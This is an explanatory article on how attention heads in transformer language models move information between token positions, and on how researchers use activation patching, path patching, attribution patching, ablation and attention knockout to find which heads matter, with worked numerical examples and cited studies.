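# What middle-layer attention heads do in language models, and whether other architectures do the same

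## What is an attention head, and what does it mean for one to gather information?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a fragment of one) that might come next. Most of these models are transformers, a design from 2017. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information from one place in the text to another. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still study because of its size, has 144 of them. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters, has 1,024. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer trained networks, want to know which heads collect the information needed for a given prediction, at what depth they do so, and whether networks without attention do this in a similar way.

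### One prompt, from tokens to prediction

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) uses the example "Beats Music is owned by". A model that has learned the fact continues this with "Apple". A tokeniser first splits the text into tokens, which are entries from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 entries and Llama 3's has 128,000 (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). If we treat each word as one token for simplicity, the prompt has five positions.

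The model looks up an embedding for each token, a vector that is the same wherever the token occurs. In Llama-3.1-8B, this vector has 4,096 components. At this stage, the vector for "Music" contains no information about "Beats".

From here on each position has its own running vector, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. It starts as the embedding, and every layer adds to it. A layer has two parts, an attention sublayer followed by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) sublayer, so at position *i* layer *l* performs the update

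$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + m_i^{l}$$

where *a* is the output of the attention sublayer and *m* that of the MLP sublayer. Addition is the only way to change the stream. A later layer can remove something only by adding its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and MLP neurons do exactly that.

The attention sublayer brings in information from other positions, while the MLP sublayer works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector there by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, multiplies the result by a second matrix and adds the product to the stream. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes the MLP sublayer as combining what attention has brought together and adding facts the model stored in training. In the running example, a head could carry "Beats" to the position of "Music", and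 an MLP sublayer there could then add what the model has learned about the company.

After the last layer, the model multiplies an unembedding matrix by the vector at the final position, "by", to get one score, or logit, for each vocabulary entry. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The model also predicts the next token at each of the other four positions, but the prompt already contains those tokens.

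Because the final vector is a sum, the logits are sums too. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives this sum with one term for each head, one for each MLP sublayer and one for the original embedding. We can therefore estimate how much a single head added to the score for "Apple". The estimate is approximate because a normalisation step before the unembedding rescales the whole sum by a factor that depends on all its terms. It is also incomplete because a head can influence the prediction indirectly by changing what later layers read.

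### The formula for one head

Leaving out normalisation and the treatment of word order, the output of one head at position *i* is

$$\text{head}(i) = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\; x_j W_V W_O, \qquad A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(x_i W_Q)\cdot(x_j W_K)}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

Here *x* is the residual stream entering the layer, the four *W* matrices are the head's learned weights, and *d<sub>h</sub>* is the dimension of the head's internal vectors, 128 in Llama-3.1-8B. The sum includes only positions up to *i* because the model must not use later tokens.

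The second half of the formula determines which positions the head reads from. The current position has a query vector, *x<sub>i</sub>W<sub>Q</sub>*, and every position up to and including the current one has a key vector, *x<sub>j</sub>W<sub>K</sub>*. When a query and a key point in similar directions, their dot product is large. Suppose that at "by" the scaled products are 4 for "Music", 1 for "owned" and 0 for each of the other three tokens. Softmax then gives "Music" a weight of about 0.91, "owned" 0.045 and the other three 0.017 each. Saying that a head attends to a token means only that this weight is large.

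The first half determines what the head copies. Each position *j* has a value vector, *x<sub>j</sub>W<sub>V</sub>*. The head averages these vectors, weighted by attention, and the output matrix *W<sub>O</sub>* converts the average into a vector of the residual stream's length. The layer adds this vector to the residual stream at position *i*, along with the outputs of its other heads.

Elhage and colleagues point out that a head's two jobs, choosing which tokens to read and what to copy from them, are separable. Once the attention weights are set, the effect of reading a token depends only on that token, not on the position reading it. This causes errors in their small models. A single head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because what it copies from "keep" is the same each time.

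Two heads can therefore attend to the same word and have opposite effects, which their attention weights alone would not show. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tests GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences about two people, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Heads L9H9 (head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero) and L10H7 both attend to "Mary" from the final position, but L9H9 raises the score for "Mary" and L10H7 lowers it.

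In each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, 32 heads share eight sets of key and value matrices, with four heads to a set. Heads that share a set can still read from different places and write different things, because each has its own query and output matrices. But editing a shared key or value matrix changes four heads at once. *Weight Patching* (2026), a study that transplants parameters between models head by head, therefore had to divide the parameters differently for Llama-3.1-8B than for the older Llama-2-13B, where every head has its own keys and values.

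### Why earlier tokens can arrive only through attention

The other parts of a standard transformer (the embedding, normalisation steps, MLP sublayers and unembedding) work on one position at a time. On their own, they would produce the same result at "by" whatever the other four words were. Geva and colleagues conclude that any information critical to the prediction must come through the attention sublayers.

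Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers. At best, it can learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Adding MLP sublayers without attention would not help much. A Llama model without its heads would still have 32 layers of computation, but it would have to predict the word after "by" from the word "by" alone.

Information can also move in steps. One head can carry information from "Beats" to "Music", and a head in a later layer can carry it from there to "by". A head can therefore matter a great deal to a prediction without doing anything at the final position. Beckmann and Queloz mention in a note that a head can read only what earlier positions contain at its own layer. If the model works out who owns the company in layer 15, at the position of "Music", no head in layer 10 can fetch the answer.

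Some recent models have a second way to move information between positions. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2026) tests Canon layers, which add to each position a weighted sum of the vectors at that position and the three before it. Two large open models, Inkling and Marin, now contain similar short convolutions. In such models, a nearby position can affect the final one without an attention head. GPT-2 and the standard Llama models have no such layers.

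Recurrent models depart much further from the pattern. A transformer keeps a key and a value for every earlier token and can go back to any of them, whereas a recurrent model carries forward only a fixed-size memory, the recurrent state, which it updates at each token. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, 2025) gives that fixed size as the reason such models have trouble retrieving things from earlier in a text.

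### Gathering is more than attending

An attention head gathers information for a prediction when its output at some position carries information from earlier positions and the prediction depends on that information. Ferrando and colleagues use "gathers" more loosely, for what every attention head does with the positions it attends to, but finding out which heads a prediction relies on requires the stricter sense.

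The claim that a head gathers information is causal. It implies that the prediction would change if someone removed or altered that information in the head's output and let the rest of the computation run. The head need not act at the final position. For example, a head that brings information from "Beats" to "Music" is gathering if the answer "Apple" depends on it. The test doesn't involve attention weights, so it also applies to a unit in a recurrent model that has none.

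A head can attend strongly to a token and gather almost nothing from it. The most common case is the attention sink, a token that draws a large share of attention whatever it is, and is usually the first in the text. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) report in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that in a typical prompt almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B falls on the opening token, which is often just a marker for the start of the text. Softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one, so the head has to put its attention somewhere. If the first token's value vector is close to zero, putting all the weight there can be harmless, because the head's output is then also close to zero and the head is effectively off.

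Barbero and colleagues studied one head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it, and the value vector there is large. Otherwise the head attends to the opening token, whose value vector is the smallest. The head is therefore active at a few positions and idle at most others.

Attention weights can miss many of the heads that are inactive on a given input. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models by setting the outputs of supposedly inactive heads to zero and checking whether accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, stayed within 1% of the original. They picked the heads afresh for each input and compared several ways of picking them. With the best measure for each model, they could zero about 12% of heads on average, compared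 with fewer than 5% when they picked heads by their attention to the first token. In Llama-3.1-8B, they could zero 17% of heads when they picked them by the size of their output and under 9% when they used first-token attention.

So the size of a head's output is usually a better guide than where it attends, but it isn't conclusive. A head that writes little on multiple-choice exam questions may write much more on computer code. A large output also proves little, because the head may have copied something that no later layer uses, or that another head cancels. Finding out whether the output matters requires an intervention. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) illustrates one that puts a component's output from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in" and checks whether the model now answers "Paris".

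Bick uses the word "gather" more narrowly, giving the name "Gather Head" to only one of a pair of heads that both gather under the general definition. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) explains the pair with a list of entries such as "scallops:50", each on its own line. The gather head condenses an entry into the line break that follows it, and an aggregate head then reads the right line break to produce the answer.

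### Which layers are the middle ones

The middle layers are roughly the middle third of a model's depth. Programmers count layers from zero, so GPT-2 small's 12 layers run from 0 to 11, and its middle third is layers 4 to 7. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31 in the standard code for the Llama 3 8B design, which *Mini-Sequence Transformer* (2024) reproduces. Its middle third is about layers 11 to 20.

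Whether a layer counts as a middle layer depends on how many layers the model has. GPT-2 small has 12, so layer 9 is in the last third and L9H9, the head that promotes "Mary", is not a middle-layer head. Llama-3.1-8B has 32, so layer 9 falls just before the middle third, while L17H24 is inside it.

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo et al., 2025) draws the boundaries elsewhere, counting everything from 20% to 85% of a model's depth as middle, or about layers 6 to 27 in a 32-layer model. It also argues that tokens largely stop exchanging information in these layers because most heads attend to the first token. If every head did this at every position, there would be no information gathering to study in the middle layers.

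Their measure counts a head as a sink when the first token receives at least 30% of its attention, averaged over all positions in the text. A head that attends to the first token at 99 positions and reads something crucial at the hundredth would still count as a sink, as Gemma's apostrophe head might. The measurements therefore support only the claim that most middle-layer heads are close to idle most of the time, and even that varies with the input. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues compared two prompts in Pythia 410M, a small research model, the amount of mixing in the early layers was nearly the same for both, while attention to the first token differed mainly in the middle layers.

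## How does activation patching find the heads that carry information?

Activation patching directly tests whether a prediction depends on the information in a head's output. The experimenter runs a model on two similar prompts, copies an activation from one run into the other, and measures how the model's output changes.

Copying in an activation from another prompt is a more selective test than ablation, which removes a component's contribution altogether. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "The Colosseum is in". A model's activations on this prompt encode that the text is English, that it states a location and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Setting an activation to zero damages whatever it contributes to any of these. Copying in the activation from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, and copying it from an Italian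 version of the sentence changes only the language.

### The procedure, with a worked example

The prompts and numbers in this example are invented. The clean prompt is "Red key: 7. Blue key: 4. The blue key is number", which the model should continue with "4". The experimenter suspects that a certain head brings this digit to the final position.

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store the head's output at the final position. The logit difference, here the score for "4" minus the score for "7", is +4.
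2. Run the model on a corrupted prompt that exchanges the digits: "Red key: 4. Blue key: 7. The blue key is number". Now "7" is the right answer. The logit difference, still "4" minus "7", is -4.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the head's output at the final position with the stored one. The later layers compute as usual from the altered residual stream. The logit difference is now +1.6.
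4. Calculate how much of the gap between the first two runs the patch has closed.

For the last step, Zhang and Nanda use a normalised score, often called recovery:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{1.6 - (-4)}{4 - (-4)} = 0.7$$

A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. The experimenter then repeats steps 3 and 4 for every other head. The heads' scores need not add up to 1, so a score of 0.7 doesn't mean that the head accounts for 70% of the behaviour.

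Activation patching can only detect information that differs between the two prompts. Here only the digits differ, so the head's output must contain something about which digit belongs to the blue key. Another head might carry the information that the question is about blue. It would score zero however much the answer depended on it, because its output is the same in both runs. To find it, the experimenter would have to keep the digits the same and change the question to "The red key is number".

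Heimersheim and Nanda also warn that a patch can raise the logit difference by breaking the model. In our example, a patch that left the model with no preference between the digits would move the logit difference from -4 to 0, for a recovery of 0.5. Patching our head moved the difference above zero, so damage alone can't explain its score. For lower scores, it is worth checking both that the logit for "4" went up and that the logit for "7" went down.

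### Restoring an answer and breaking it

The example copies a clean activation into a corrupted run. This is called denoising, and it tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the answer. Noising copies a corrupted activation into a clean run to test whether the clean activation is necessary to keep the answer. The two methods can identify different heads.

Suppose two heads both bring "4" to the final position and either is enough. Denoising either head restores the answer, so both look important. But both look irrelevant under noising, because noising one head leaves the answer unchanged while the other still supplies the digit. Real models contain such redundancy, including backup heads that become active only when another head fails (self-repair).

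Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that needs two components to complete "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer promotes "Prize" when it receives both words. If the corrupted prompt is two random words, denoising the head does not restore "Prize" because "Peace" is still missing, but noising the head stops the model from predicting "Prize".

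Denoising the neuron alone restores "Prize", even though the head's output in that run is still corrupted, because the neuron's stored value already reflects everything that happened before it in the clean run. A high denoising score therefore shows that the information had reached this component, but a component several layers earlier may have collected it. This is easy to misread when studying which heads gather information, because a late head can score close to 1 by passing on what a middle-layer head fetched.

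### From layers to positions to heads

Experimenters usually start by patching the whole residual stream at one layer and one position at a time. This shows which positions hold the information at each layer. They then patch single heads around the layers where the information moves from one position to another.

García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, used activation patching on GPT-2 small with prompts such as "The Cane Knee Lender (CK", where the next letter should be "L". They noised the model by patching in activations from prompts with a different third word. In the early layers, patching the residual stream at the capital letter of "Lender" ruined the prediction. From layer 8 of 12, the sensitive position began to shift to the last token of the prompt, so some component had to be moving information about the letter there. Patching individual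 heads identified L8H11, L9H9, L10H10 and L11H4, while patching MLP sublayers had little effect. They examined attention only after this, and found that L8H11 attends mostly to the capital letter needed for the prediction.

They also tried two other corruptions, which traced different inputs to the same prediction. Changing the earlier words gave weaker effects spread over more heads, including L5H8, the only head named here that is in the middle third of GPT-2 small. Changing the acronym's earlier letters, "CK", had a large effect at the last position in every layer.

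*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) narrowed the search further in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images as well as text. Its language part has 36 layers and 1,152 heads. Each image was a strip of panels, each containing a shape and a letter, and the questions had the form "What is the letter inside the star?" The two runs used different images and different questions, chosen so that each kind of information a patch could carry would lead to a different answer. For example, if the patch carried the location of the right panel, the model would name the letter at that location in the second image. If it carried the finished answer, the model would repeat the answer from the first run.

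The first patches replaced the residual stream at the colon where the model produces its answer. Patching at any layer up to 20 changed almost nothing. At layers 23 to 29 the patch carried the location of the panel, and from layer 30 it carried the answer letter. Patching the other text positions showed that the location was present earlier, at the word for the shape, around layers 16 to 20.

Next, Gandikota and colleagues patched the heads at that word one by one. The 16 with the largest effects were in layers 15 to 21, all within the model's middle third. Patching these 16 together transferred the location in 85.9% of cases, compared with at most 0.1% for 16 random heads from the same layers, so the transfer doesn't come merely from replacing 16 heads at once. They ranked the heads on 200 pairs of runs, used another 100 to choose how many to keep, and measured the effect on 500 new pairs,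 so the result isn't due to selecting heads that happened to do well on the test pairs.

Finally, they patched the parts of a head separately. Transferring the queries of eight heads transferred the request, such as "star", in 81.0% of cases. Giving eight heads the other image's keys transferred the panel layout in 83.1% of cases. In this task, the middle-layer heads match a request against a layout, and the letter itself arrives later.

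### Path patching isolates one connection

When an experimenter patches a head, every later component can respond. Suppose head A affects the answer and head B reads from A. A may work entirely through B, or it may act on the answer directly while B strengthens or weakens the effect. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that ordinary patching cannot distinguish these two cases. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced in their study of the "Mary and John" sentences, distinguishes them by changing only what one component receives from another.

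Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, generalised the method to any set of paths. Consider a network with two layers, *f*<sub>0</sub> and *f*<sub>1</sub>, that each add their output to a residual stream. The input *x* appears four times in the full expression for the output, once for each path through the network:

$$f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

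In a normal run, all four copies are the same. To test whether the second layer uses the first layer's output, the experimenter replaces only *x*<sub>3</sub> with the corrupted input. If the model's output barely changes, that connection doesn't matter for this prediction, although the first layer may still matter through *x*<sub>1</sub>.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied this to induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote the token that followed it. In the simplest account, a head in an earlier layer marks each token with the one before it, and the induction head then attends to the token marked with the current one. They tested this account in a small model with two layers of attention and no MLPs. They kept only the paths in the account and fed unrelated text into all other paths to the model's two induction heads. The account explained 28.2%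 of the two heads' effect on the model's errors. Adding paths through first-layer heads that attend to their own position, and so pass on the current token in another form, raised the figure to 48.6%.

Gandikota and colleagues used the same idea to follow the panel's location from the word for the shape to the colon. They suspected that 16 other heads, mostly in layers 19 to 23, carried it. When only these heads could read from the patched word, the location still reached the colon in 89.0% of cases. When the patch stayed in place but these heads read the original values, the model returned to its original answer in 99.8% of cases. The heads are therefore nearly sufficient and nearly necessary for carrying the location to the colon.

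### Attribution patching estimates the effects quickly

Patching every head in Llama-3.1-8B takes 1,024 runs for each pair of prompts, and many more if the experimenter patches each position separately. Patching every neuron individually would take too many runs to be practical. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

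*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes an algorithm that narrows the search by working backward from the output. It patches each connection leading into the output, keeps the important ones, and repeats the process only for the components those connections come from. This still requires many runs.

Attribution patching replaces the runs with an estimate from calculus. If *a* is a component's current activation, *a′* is the one the experimenter would patch in, and *M* is the score, such as the logit difference, then

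$$\text{estimated effect} = (a' - a)\cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}$$

The gradient on the right measures how fast the score changes as the activation changes. One backward pass, a calculation also used in training, computes this gradient for every component at once. Two forward passes supply the activations, so the method needs three passes instead of thousands.

The estimate assumes that the score changes along a straight line, but attention often doesn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head gives a token 99% of its attention and a patch would lower that token's query–key score by 6. The token's attention weight would fall to about 20%, but the straight-line estimate is a fall of only 6 percentage points, because the softmax curve is almost flat near 99%. Kramár and colleagues found many important queries and keys that attribution patching had missed for this reason. They correct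 the problem by recomputing the softmax exactly and approximating only what comes after it. They also found that when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, a small error in the estimate of either one can hide a real effect. For these cases, they block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the sizes of the resulting estimates.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the remaining error to the rest of the network. When they compared the curvature of the whole network's response with the curvature at the patched component, the former was 2 to 66 times as large and the two were almost uncorrelated. Writing *δ* for the change in activation and *H* for the matrix of second derivatives of the score, they flag an estimate as unreliable when this ratio is high:

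$$R = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\,|\delta^{\top} H \delta|}{|\text{estimated effect}|}$$

The numerator is the largest term that the straight-line estimate leaves out. When the ratio is near 1, this term is about as large as the estimate itself and could reverse its sign. Adding the missing term takes one more backward pass. In Llama-3.1-8B, a version that applies the patch in five small steps cut the error by up to 82%.

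Kramár and colleagues use attribution patching only to pick the top candidates, which they then confirm with real patches. This removes false positives but still misses any head that attribution patching ranked too low. They therefore also patch random groups of the remaining components to estimate how large an effect they could have missed.

### The choice of corruption and metric

Zhang and Nanda showed how much the results depend on details that experimenters had often treated as minor. They compared two ways of corrupting a prompt. One adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the key tokens, and the other replaces those tokens with similar ones, for example by changing "The Eiffel Tower" to "The Colosseum".

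Earlier work that corrupted the input with noise suggested that GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, recalls facts in its early-middle MLP sublayers. Zhang and Nanda reproduced a clear peak in the patching effect around layer 16 with noise, but it almost vanished when they replaced tokens instead. Across several settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with token replacement.

Tests on GPT-2 small suggest a reason. On clean prompts about Mary and John, the heads that copy the answer gave "Mary" an average of 0.58 of their attention. With token replacement, they attended just as sharply to the other name. With noise, they split their attention, giving 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other. Restoring the heads that normally direct their attention brought back the full logit difference after token replacement, but only about half of it after noise. Noise seems to disrupt the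 mechanism under study as well as remove the information, which is a good reason to prefer token replacement where suitable tokens exist.

The choice of metric also affects which heads are detected. L11H10, like L10H7, lowers the score of the right name in GPT-2 small. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they measured effects as changes in probability, the negative cutoff was -0.027. But the corrupted prompt had already reduced the right name's probability to 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that. L11H10's effect was -0.022, which missed the cutoff. They detected both heads when they used logit difference, which has no lower limit.

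Even the choice of which word to change affected which heads were found. Corrupting the second "John" revealed at most one of the three main heads that copy the answer, whereas corrupting the first mentions of the two names revealed all three with almost every technique. A head missing from one patching experiment may handle something that the experiment held constant.

### States the model never produces

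The results for noise suggest a possible problem with patching in general. A patched run combines activations from two runs, possibly in a way that no real prompt would produce. The model's response may then be poor evidence of how it normally works.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) studies patches that change an activation along a single direction. Its toy network turns an input *x* into three hidden values, (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs twice the second value plus the third. The output is always *x* and comes entirely from the third value, because the first has no effect on the output and the second is always zero.

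An experimenter runs the network on 1 and patches in the activation from a run on 5, but only along the direction that mixes the first two values equally. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch gets this output by using a difference in the first value to switch on the second, which is never active in a normal run. Because the output is exactly what a successful patch would give, the experimenter could wrongly conclude that this direction is where the network stores *x*.

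They found a similar case in GPT-2 small. They searched the layer 8 MLP for a direction that carries the order of the two names, and patching the direction they found reduced the logit difference by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the MLP's output, the figure fell to 13.5%. Patching the MLP's whole activation made the model slightly more confident in its original answer. A direction in the residual stream after layer 8 lost much less of its effect in a comparable test, going from 140.7% to 127.5%. A figure above 100% means that the patch reversed the model's preference on average.

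Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They applied the same test to the toy network's third value, which everyone agrees carries the signal. That value failed the test, because removing the part of its direction that can't affect the output left only 20% of the effect. They also note that the MLP direction in GPT-2 small changed the predicted name in 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find anything.

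The toy calculation shows that the test can reject a good direction, but the result for the whole MLP doesn't depend on that test and still counts against the claim that the MLP carries the order of the names. Makelov and colleagues admit that the MLP could contain two signals that normally cancel, but they think this unlikely, partly because they found equally effective directions after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

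Most of the experiments on heads in this section replace a head's whole output, so they involve no search for a convenient direction. They can still create unnatural combinations, because the residual stream then contains one head's output from the clean run and everything else from the corrupted run. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, use simple geometry to show why such mixing is risky. If a model's natural states fill a disc of radius *r*, combining the horizontal coordinate of its rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of its highest point gives a point 1.41*r* from the centre, outside the disc. They also tested three common methods, including searches for directions, and all three produced states that differed from natural ones.

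The unnatural part of a patched state is harmless if later layers ignore it. Grant and colleagues built a small circuit to show how it can mislead when later layers use it. The circuit has three hidden units, and natural examples of class A activate either the first or the second. Patching an example of class B towards A changed the decision to A, but for one input it did so only through the third unit, which no natural example activates. When the researchers varied the context, the same patch could produce a third answer, C, which an experimenter who checked only the first context would have missed and reported a success.

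Makelov and colleagues recommend patching the residual stream, because everything that reaches a later layer at that position passes through it, and confirming a result with evidence other than the change in output. Grant and colleagues want experimenters to report how far their patched states are from natural ones and to repeat the test in varied contexts. When training the search for directions, they also added a penalty that pulls each patched state towards the average of natural states with the same meaning. In a seven-billion-parameter model, this brought the states closer to natural ones without making the patches less accurate. The penalty doesn't guarantee that no hidden pathway is active, and Grant and colleagues have no general method for telling which unnatural states are harmful.

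## What does removing a head, or blocking its attention, show?

Ablation measures how much worse a model's predictions become without a head. Unlike activation patching, it needs no matched second prompt, so it works on any text. But a head's output is one vector in a sum, so removing it means replacing it with another vector, and the choice of replacement affects which heads look important.

### Four ways to remove a head

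Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compare the common replacements and propose a new one, optimal ablation.

| Ablation | What replaces the head's output | Question it answers | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | How does the model do with nothing from this head? | Later layers may rely on a constant part of the output, so a head that carries no information can look important |
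| Mean | The head's average output over a set of prompts | Does the model need the part of the output that varies between prompts? | Whatever all the prompts in the set share stays in the average |
| Resample | The head's output on another prompt, picked at random | Does it matter that the output comes from this prompt? | The other prompt's information can push the model towards a wrong answer |
| Optimal | The constant vector that does the least damage on the task | How well could the model do if this output carried no information about the prompt? | The constant can favour the most common answer in the task |

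An invented example shows how zero and mean ablation can disagree. A model answers "yes" when a score is above zero and "no" when it is below. Head A adds 3 to the score on every prompt. Head B adds 1 when the right answer is "yes" and subtracts 1 when it is "no". The rest of the model always subtracts 3, so the score is 1 or -1 and the answer is always right.

Setting A to zero changes the score by 3, while setting B to zero changes it by 1, so zero ablation ranks A first. Mean ablation replaces a head's output with its average, which changes nothing for A because A always outputs 3. If the two answers are equally common, B's average output is 0, so mean ablation of B changes the score by 1 and ranks B first. Only B carries information about the prompt, so mean ablation is the better guide to which head gathers information. Zero ablation correctly shows something different, that the model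 breaks without A's constant output.

Resampling also does damage by inserting false information. Half the time, B's output from a random prompt has the wrong sign, and the model gives the wrong answer as confidently as it gave the right one. Li and Janson call this spoofing and distinguish it from deletion, which only removes information. A replacement can also contradict what other heads carry, which creates an unnatural state, as patching can.

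Optimal ablation keeps spoofing to a minimum. If *M(x)* is the intact model's prediction on prompt *x*, *M(x; a)* is its prediction with the head's output fixed at *a*, and *L* measures how far apart two predictions are, the replacement is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[L\big(M(x;a),\,M(x)\big)\big]$$

Li and Janson find this constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean. No other replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage on average, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants, each of which does at least as much damage as the best one. Any extra damage from zero, mean or resample ablation must therefore come from spoofing.

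They measured this in GPT-2 small, using the sentences about Mary and John. For the median component, optimal ablation did 33% as much damage as mean ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 11% as much as zero ablation. They also compared each method's ranking of components with the ranking from patching in activations from a matched prompt with different names. The rank correlation was 0.91 for optimal ablation, 0.83 for both mean and resample ablation, and 0.59 for zero ablation. Mean ablation therefore looks like a reasonable choice for ranking heads when compute is limited. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) also provides evidence against zero ablation. It cuts a model down to the components that one task needs, and zero ablation required keeping more components to maintain performance.

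### Blocking one position from reading another

Ablation removes everything a head writes. Attention knockout instead blocks one position from attending to another in chosen layers, which tests whether information has to travel between those two positions. Geva and colleagues used it to trace how models recall facts. *Instruction Anchor* (2026) writes the attention weights with an extra term, the mask *M*:

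$$A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}} + M_{ij}\right)$$

Transformers already use this mask to hide later tokens by setting it to minus infinity when *j* comes after *i* and to 0 otherwise. For a knockout, the experimenter also sets it to minus infinity for the pair to be blocked, usually in every head of the chosen layers. The exponential of minus infinity is 0, so softmax gives the blocked token no weight.

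The other weights then grow in proportion until they sum to one again. If *b* is the blocked position, each remaining weight becomes

$$A'_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}}{1 - A_{ib}}$$

In the earlier example, a head at "by" gave "Music" a weight of 0.91. Blocking "Music" raises the weight on "owned" from 0.045 to about 0.48 and on each of the other three tokens from 0.017 to about 0.17. The head now outputs a mixture of information from tokens that previously had very little weight, so a knockout can insert misleading content as well as remove information. Setting the score for "Music" to zero instead of minus infinity would still leave it with about 15% of the attention.

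Controls help separate these effects. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) blocks one kind of connection in windows of four layers, or in all layers, and compares the result with blocking other kinds of connection in the same layers. *Back to the Question* (2026) blocks connections in layers 9 to 17 of the 28-layer model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and counts both the answers that change from wrong to right and those that change from right to wrong.

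If a knockout doesn't change the prediction, the prediction may still depend on information from the blocked token. Suppose an experimenter blocks attention from "by" to "Music" from layer 10 onwards. The information may already have reached the position of "by" in layer 5. Or it may have reached the position of "owned", which "by" can still attend to. Blocking attention from "by" to "Music" in every layer would prevent the direct transfer, but the information could still pass through "owned".

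Papers use different names for these methods. Mean ablation usually means replacing a head's output with a fixed average, but *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) uses "mean-ablate" for giving every position up to the current one an equal attention weight. The head then can't weight some positions more than others, but it still brings in information from all of them.

### What a probe can read and what the model uses

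In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) compared removing information from the residual stream with cutting an attention connection. They trained small transformers, with two layers and one head per layer, on balanced strings of brackets such as "([{}])". The basic task had 20 kinds of bracket, nested up to ten deep. A closing bracket must match the most recent opening bracket that is still open, so after "([{}" the correct closing bracket is "]". For pairs at least ten positions apart, the models closed the bracket correctly at least 98.2% of the time.

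The researchers then trained probes, which are simple models that predict a property from a network's activations. One probe predicted depth, the number of brackets currently open, and its predictions correlated with the true values at 0.67. Another predicted how far apart two tokens are in the nesting structure, with a correlation of 0.35. The researchers read the position of the matching opening bracket directly from the attention weights, because the second layer's head, L1H0, put about 98% or more of its attention there.

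To test whether the models used what the probes had found, they removed the relevant directions from the residual stream. If the columns of *U* are perpendicular unit vectors spanning those directions, the intervention replaces the activation *h* with

$$h' = h - UU^{\top}h$$

Removing the depth directions did not lower accuracy on four harder versions of the task. Removing eight of the 64 dimensions, chosen to match the distance probe, lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, while removing eight random dimensions lowered it by 48.5. Blocking L1H0 from attending to the matching opening bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 96.7 points in the harder versions. Blocking a random connection lowered it by only 1.4 points, but this is an easy comparison because most connections carried almost no attention.

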